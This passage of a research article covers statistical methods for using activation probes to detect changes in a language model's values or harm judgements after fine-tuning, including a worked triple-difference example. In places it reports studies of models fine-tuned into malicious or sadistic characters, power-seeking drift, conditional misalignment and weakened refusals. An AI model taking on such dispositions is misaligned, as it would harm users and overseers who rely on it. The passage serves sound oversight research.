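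Subtracting the average change on neutral prompts removes c but not a. To see how much a matters, Shire and Kim calculated what the flagged share would be if only the mean and spread of the harmless scores had changed. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90% of the 63 cases whose results they had predicted in advance. When they let only the mean change, this fell to 73%. In the 22 cases where the share had really changed, the figures were 77% and 41%, so correcting for the mean alone would often have failed where a correction was needed.

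Tsatsos found the same weakness at the threshold where a logistic regression assigns equal probability to "safe" and "unsafe". On the base models, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the OR-Bench requests that only sound harmful, compared with 38 to 68% on the distilled models. Anyone who took these shares at face value would conclude that distillation had made the models represent more harmless requests as harmful.

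A threshold chosen on one set of prompts can also work badly on another, even without fine-tuning. Tsatsos set a threshold on each base model that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts. The same threshold caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, because these score lower. A researcher who scored the original model on one list of outcomes and the fine-tuned model on another could have the same problem.

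### Levels depend on format and on the subject of the training

In three of Shire and Kim's model pairs, the text around the prompt changed along with the weights, because each model used its own chat format. The largest jump was in OLMo-2, where the probe flagged safe XSTest prompts about ten times as often after the update. The base model received raw text and the fine-tuned model received a chat template, so either the format or the weights could have caused the increase.

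The reading position can reverse the result. From the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 to that of Llama 3.1, the share of harmless prompts flagged more than doubled when the probe averaged over the user's tokens, but fell by at least half when it read the last token of the template. The second reading also used a newly selected layer, so the position may not be the only cause. A value researcher who had only one of these readings would have reported a clear rise or a clear fall in the average score, depending on which one it was.

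Scores shifted more when the fine-tuning data shared the probe's subject. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for just 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and at the worst layer the probe then flagged 21 times the intended share of harmless prompts. After 25 steps on general instructions, the worst layer gave 1.6 times the intended share. They trained only one model on each dataset, so chance differences between runs could explain part of the gap. Value probes are usually closer to the first case, because researchers apply them to models trained on the preferences the probes measure.

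A harm detector is easy to correct after fine-tuning. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and used their scores to set a new threshold, which brought the flagged share back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target on average. This works because a harmless prompt is still harmless after fine-tuning. With a value probe, however, fine-tuning may have made an outcome attractive that the original model was indifferent to, and resetting the scale on such outcomes would erase the change the researcher is looking for.

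### Value probes on fine-tuned characters

The right answers for a harm detector are the same before and after fine-tuning, so a stable AUC means the detector still works. A value probe, however, is supposed to track the model's current preferences, which fine-tuning can change. If the probe's ranking of outcomes stays the same, either the preferences didn't change or the probe missed the change.

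Gilg and colleagues account for this in their test on the fine-tuned Llama characters. If a frozen probe only reproduces the original model's preferences, its scores should correlate with a character's utilities about as well as the original model's utilities do, or slightly less because the probe is imperfect. The baseline is therefore the correlation between the original model's utilities and the character's. If a probe beats it, the probe's scores reflect something about the character's own preferences.

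The probe beat this baseline for all eleven characters, which is evidence that some of the representation survived a change of character. But for the character that hid malice in its advice, the correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variance in utility. A probe this weak can show a tendency over hundreds of tasks, but it poorly predicts the character's preference for any one of them.

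The sadistic version of Qwen-3.5-122B gave the opposite result. Gilg and colleagues compared it with the original model on 1,207 tasks and tested transfer in both directions.

| Probe fitted on | Correlation with the original model's utilities | Correlation with the sadist's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.94 | −0.10 |
| Sadist | 0.05 | 0.71 |

Each column uses activations from the model whose utilities it names. Gilg and colleagues conclude that preferences transfer much less well between models with different weights than between personas created by a prompt. But the persona prompt changed along with the weights, so they measured only two of the four combinations of weights and prompt needed to separate the causes.

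| | No persona prompt | Sadistic persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Measured | Not measured |
| Fine-tuned weights | Not measured | Measured |

If the original probe worked on the original weights with the sadistic prompt but failed on the fine-tuned weights without it, the weights would be responsible. The reverse pattern would point to the prompt. The result would be harder to interpret if the probe failed in both cases, since either change might be enough to break it, or in neither, since the two changes might matter only together.

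Results from prompted personas don't supply the missing evidence. The transfer correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 that Gilg and colleagues cite for comparison come from Gemma, a different model. In Qwen with its original weights, an evil persona prompt nearly eliminated the difference between the probe's scores for harmful and harmless tasks but didn't reverse it. The prompt could therefore have caused at least some of the failure.

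The figure of −0.10 also lacks the baseline used for the Llama characters, which here would be the correlation between the sadist's utilities and the original model's. Gilg and colleagues instead compare it with the 0.94 and 0.71 that the two probes reached on their own models. The sadist ranked harmful requests near the top and maths at the bottom, roughly the reverse of the original model's ranking by topic. If the two sets of utilities correlated at −0.5, a probe that only repeated the original preferences would score about −0.47, and −0.10 would count as partial transfer.

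### A guide to the statistics

The table shows how four kinds of change affect each statistic when the model's preferences stay the same. A template often adds a similar amount to every score, while exposure mainly shifts the scores of the trained outcomes.

| Statistic | Same amount added to every score | All scores stretched or compressed | One group of outcomes shifted | Value direction rotated |
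|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation or AUC | No effect | No effect | Can change a lot | Often falls slightly |
| Difference between two groups' averages | No effect | Grows or shrinks in proportion | Changes by the full shift | Usually shrinks |
| Average score | Changes by the full amount | Changes unless the average is zero | Changes with the size of the group | Unpredictable |
| Share above a fixed threshold | Can change many times over | Can change many times over | Changes if the group crosses the threshold | Unpredictable |
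| Accuracy of a refitted probe | No effect | No effect | Can rise if the group also differs in utility | No effect |

None of these statistics is reliable for comparing two models that receive different prompts. Even the AUC of Tsatsos's probes was 0.09 to 0.24 lower on OR-Bench than on XSTest with the same base model.

Utilities have no natural zero, so choices between outcomes cannot confirm that a model now values everything more. As measures of value, the average score and the share above a threshold are therefore meaningful only relative to reference outcomes, in which case they measure differences between groups of outcomes.

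Refitted accuracy shows whether preferences can still be read from the activations, which helps determine whether a frozen probe's failure is due to the probe. It is robust partly because it doesn't measure most of what a researcher wants to know. If fine-tuning reversed all of a model's preferences, a refitted probe could predict them as well as before.

Rank correlations are better suited to checking each model's scores against its own choices than to comparing scores before and after fine-tuning. A high correlation between the before and after scores is weak evidence that no values changed. Suppose 500 outcomes have scores with a standard deviation of 1, and fine-tuning raises ten scores that were average by 2 each. The old and new scores still correlate at about 0.96, even though the model may have acquired a strong new preference.

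The difference between groups shows this change, because the ten outcomes have risen by 2 relative to the rest. It is therefore the best main statistic for most claims about particular values. However, rescaling the scores also rescales the difference. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, the gap between real and made-up entities in Llama shrank by more than half although the AUC hardly changed. Matching the two groups on their original scores largely avoids this problem, but it doesn't help if exposure has shifted only the trained group, so the comparison still needs held-out outcomes and a control fine-tune.

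## A worked comparison with numbers

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model on A/B questions to make it value animal welfare more, and a researcher wants to know whether the model's preferences changed beyond those questions. All the data in this example are invented.

### The crossed design

The researcher lists outcomes that improve animal welfare (the target items) and keeps a random half of them out of the fine-tuning data. A second list of neutral items, such as "A shop moves its clock to another wall", also stays out of the data. The researcher presents items in the A/B format used in training and in a new format, a plain sentence. For each format, the researcher fits a probe on the original model, freezes it, and applies it to the fine-tuned model and to a control model trained on the same questions without the intended preferences.

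This crossed design combines each kind of item with each format and each model, so the researcher can compare two readings that differ in only one respect. The table gives the average change from the original model, in standard deviations of the original model's scores in the same format.

| Model | Items | Trained format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Target, trained | +1.50 | +0.95 |
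| Fine-tuned | Target, held out | +0.90 | +0.45 |
| Fine-tuned | Neutral, held out | | +0.15 |
| Control | Target, held out | | +0.20 |
| Control | Neutral, held out | | +0.15 |

A researcher who tested only the trained items in the trained format would report a rise of 1.50. If the original scores follow a normal distribution, this rise would lift an average outcome above 93% of the others.

The main estimate doesn't need the empty cells, but a full study would fill them. For example, the control's scores on trained items would show how much scores on those items rise from exposure alone.

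### From 1.50 to 0.25

The exposure effect is the change on trained items minus the change on held-out items in the same format:

- trained format: 1.50 − 0.90 = 0.60
- new format: 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50

The format effect, which is the format interaction defined earlier, compares the two formats for the same items:

- trained items: 1.50 − 0.95 = 0.55
- held-out items: 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45

The two exposure effects differ by 0.10, as do the two format effects. This difference is the interaction between exposure and format, and it means exposure adds slightly more in the trained format than outside it.

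Held-out target items in the new format avoid both effects as far as the design allows, and they rose by 0.45. Neutral items rose by 0.15 in the same format, which leaves 0.30. In the control, target items rose by 0.05 more than neutral ones, although nobody had trained it to value them. The adjusted estimate is therefore

(0.45 − 0.15) − (0.20 − 0.15) = 0.25

This is one sixth of the first reading. It would lift an average outcome above about 60% of the others, instead of 93%.

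The 0.30 is a difference-in-differences, the change in one group minus the change in another. Subtracting the control's 0.05 makes the result a triple difference. *Decomposing Triple-Differences Regression under Staggered Adoption* (2023) describes the comparison subtracted last as a "placebo", which has the same structure but no treatment. If training on questions about animals raises the score of any sentence about animals, whatever answers the model learns, then both the 0.30 and the control's 0.05 are too high. *The Triple Difference Estimator* (2020) shows that the difference between two biased comparisons is unbiased if the bias is the same in both.

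The fine-tuned model and the control started from the same original model, so its scores cancel and the sum can also be done in another order:

(0.45 − 0.20) − (0.15 − 0.15) = 0.25 − 0

The second bracket is zero because neutral items changed equally in both models. This is some evidence that the control drifted about as far as the fine-tuned model.

The closest published experiment suggests that this example doesn't exaggerate the control's share of the movement. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions with either correct or subtly harmful answers, then measured how far its activations moved along a direction for power-seeking. Training on correct answers didn't make the model's behaviour less aligned on the related test, but it caused a shift about twice as large as the additional shift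 from harmful content. Without the control, most of the movement would have looked like a change in disposition.

### How many items the estimate needs

The adjusted estimate combines four averages. Suppose that the changes for individual items have a standard deviation of 0.6 within each group, and that the four averages are independent. With n items per group, the standard error is

0.6 × √(4/n) = 1.2/√n

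and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| Items per group | 95% interval | Range around 0.25 | Smallest change detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±0.37 | −0.12 to 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 160 | ±0.19 | 0.06 to 0.44 | 0.27 |

Halving the interval takes four times as many items. The last column uses Kaplan's rule that the smallest reliably detectable change is 2.8 standard errors. If the true change is 0.25, a study with 40 items per group would miss it about three times in four. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 181 items per group.

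These intervals assume independent items. If the 40 items are ten outcomes in four phrasings each, and the phrasings of an outcome always change together, the study has only ten independent items per group and the interval grows to ±0.74. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for related questions made the standard error on one reading test three times larger. Treating each outcome, with all its phrasings, as one unit solves this problem.

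*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against intervals based on the normal distribution when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. The problem should be smaller for average probe scores than for accuracy near 0 or 100%. But if a few items change far more than the rest, 40 items may be too few for the formula.

### Pairing items across models

The four averages are not independent, because the fine-tuned model and the control receive the same items. If the original model gives an item an unusually low score, the item's change tends to look large in both models. Subtracting the control's score from the fine-tuned model's score item by item removes this shared variation.

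If the changes in the two models have a correlation of r across items, pairing multiplies the width of the interval by √(1 − r). With r = 0.5, the interval for 40 items shrinks from ±0.37 to ±0.26. With r = 0.75 it shrinks to ±0.19, as much as using 160 unpaired items. The researcher can calculate r from the scores already collected, so pairing costs nothing. (Miller's worked example puts the saving in variance at one third for a correlation of 0.5, but the formula in the same paper gives one half.)

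Running the same prompts again would not make a probe comparison more precise, because a model's activation at a fixed token of a fixed prompt is the same each time, apart from rounding. Written answers do vary between samples, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that this variation is usually a larger source of noise than the choice of questions when two models are compared on the same questions. A more precise probe comparison requires new items or new training runs.

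### Why several training runs are needed

All the intervals so far apply to one fine-tuned model and one control, and leave out random differences between training runs. In Kaplan's experiments, training on the same data with a different random seed changed the readings for some traits by as much as a fifth of the shift that entirely harmful answers produced. Changing the sample of test prompts moved the readings by only 1 to 3%. An interval based on prompts alone may therefore be far too narrow, though the seed comparison used only three pairs of runs.

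Suppose the gap between target and neutral items has a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs, in both the fine-tuned model and the control. The table shows the interval for 160 unpaired items per group.

| Training runs of each model | 95% interval | Range around 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs ignored | ±0.19 | 0.06 to 0.44 |
| 1 | ±0.33 | −0.08 to 0.58 |
| 4 | ±0.23 | 0.02 to 0.48 |

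With one run of each, the interval would be ±0.28 even with unlimited items, so the researcher could not distinguish 0.25 from zero.

A few runs also give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tunes of a 35-billion-parameter model gave a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The paper estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per condition, which is beyond the budget of many studies. Domingues and colleagues trained each of 104 combinations of model and dataset once, and they state that their uncertainty estimates don't capture the full variation between runs.

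More runs can't replace more items either, since every run is tested on the same items. The Multi-Bootstrap from *The MultiBERTs* (2021) accounts for variation in both runs and items by repeatedly resampling them with replacement and recalculating the estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a statistical model that estimates how much of the variance comes from each source. With only four runs, either method will give a rough answer.

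### Testing the assumptions

**Effects may not be additive.** The interaction of 0.10 depends on measuring effects by subtraction. Exposure adds more in the trained format (0.60 against 0.50), but its relative effect is larger in the new format, where trained items rose 2.1 times as much as held-out ones, compared with 1.7 times in the trained format. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) examines the general problem that two groups can change in parallel on one scale but not on another. The adjusted estimate avoids part of this problem by using only held-out items in the new format, but it still depends on drift adding the same amount to the gap between target and neutral items in both models.

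That assumption can fail if the two lists differ in style. Suppose that long items drift by 0.4 in the fine-tuned model and 0.2 in the control, while short items don't drift. If three quarters of the target items are long but only a quarter of the neutral ones are, drift widens the gap between the lists by 0.2 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the control. The adjusted estimate is then 0.1 too high. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) shows that simple subtraction can be badly biased in such cases. In this example, matching the neutral items to the target items in length would remove the error.

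**The probe may be weaker in the new format.** Held-out items rose by 0.90 in the trained format and 0.45 in the new one. If the probe's scores correlate with the model's utilities at 0.8 in the trained format but only 0.4 in the new one, a real rise of 1.125 standard deviations in utility would produce both numbers. The whole format effect could then come from the probe. Dividing each change by the correlation is not a safe correction, because it also magnifies drift and noise. A better approach is to report the probe's accuracy in each format and choose another new format if the accuracy is low.

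**The control's values may also change.** The control's gap of 0.05 might combine 0.15 of drift with a real fall of 0.10 in how much the control values animal welfare. The fine-tuned model's real change would then be 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, not 0.25. Kaplan's controls show that this is a practical concern. After training on correct medical advice, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with its reasoning switched off. The researcher should therefore compare the control's choices with the original model's.

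**An average can hide a conditional preference.** A mean rise of 0.25 could come from a fifth of the target items rising by 1.25 while the rest stay the same. The changes would then have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the assumed 0.6 does not rule this out, but a plot of individual items might reveal it. The problem also arose in Kaplan's preliminary run, where the average over seven kinds of behaviour barely changed after harmful fine-tuning, although the score for declining self-interested options fell by about 18 points.

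The adjusted estimate also excludes any preference that appears only in the trained format, such as the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found. The researcher can look for such a preference by computing the same estimate in the trained format, which requires neutral items and control readings in that format too.

**The procedure may find effects that don't exist.** *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead fish. It reports that probing can similarly produce plausible findings in randomly initialized networks. One way to check for this is to fit many probes to shuffled utilities and count how often the adjusted estimate reaches 0.25. Another is to treat one control run as the fine-tuned model and a second as its control. The adjusted estimate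 should then be near zero.

Passing these tests doesn't show that the procedure can detect a real change. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) recommends adding positive controls, which are cases with a known effect. Kaplan trained models on different shares of harmful answers. At shares of 25%, 50% and 75%, Qwen's power-seeking reading reached 20%, 49% and 71% of its full shift. For animal welfare, the researcher could similarly vary the share of training questions with the intended answers.

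### The verdict and other possible patterns

With 160 items per group and four runs of each model, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.48. If the model's choices on the held-out items shifted in the same direction, fine-tuning probably raised its preference for animal welfare beyond the trained questions, but by much less than 1.50. Testing one new format is not enough to show that the change is general.

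With 40 unpaired items and one run, the researcher could not tell whether the model's values had changed. Even ignoring variation between runs, the 90% interval extends to 0.56, so the researcher could only say that a larger change is unlikely.

Other results would support different conclusions.

| Pattern | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Only trained items in the trained format rise | Exposure or learned answers to particular questions |
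| Trained items rise in both formats, held-out items in neither | A trace of training on those items, or a preference limited to them |
| Trained and held-out target items rise, but only in the trained format | A conditional preference, or an effect of the format on the probe |
| Target items rise equally in the fine-tuned model and the control | An effect of the prompts or format, not of the intended preferences |
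| Target and neutral items rise equally in the fine-tuned model, and neither rises in the control | A very broad change in values, or drift that the control didn't reproduce |
| Held-out target items rise in every format, well above neutral items and the control, and choices shift too | A general change in the targeted values |
| The adjusted estimate is clearly positive, but choices don't shift | A change in something the probe detects other than preference, or one too weak to alter choices |
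| The adjusted estimate is near zero with a narrow interval, but choices shift | A change in preferences that the probe misses |
| The adjusted estimate is near zero with a wide interval | No conclusion about whether values changed |

### What to disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, asks for the number of items, an example item and response, measures of uncertainty and the number of runs. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds how the choice of models and setup could affect a comparison. A before-and-after probe comparison should disclose:

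1. the original and fine-tuned models, how the control was trained, and the number of training runs of each;
2. the number of items and independent outcomes in each group, with an example from each group and the evidence that held-out items were absent from the fine-tuning data;
3. the exact prompts, including templates, system text and reasoning settings, with the layer and reading position;
4. the data used to fit the probe, and its accuracy in each format on each model;
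5. the average change in every cell of the design, not only the adjusted estimate;
6. the interval, whether it covers variation between items, runs or both, and the smallest change the study could reliably detect;
7. both models' choices on the same items, and the control's;
8. which comparisons, exclusions and thresholds the researcher fixed before seeing the fine-tuned model's scores.
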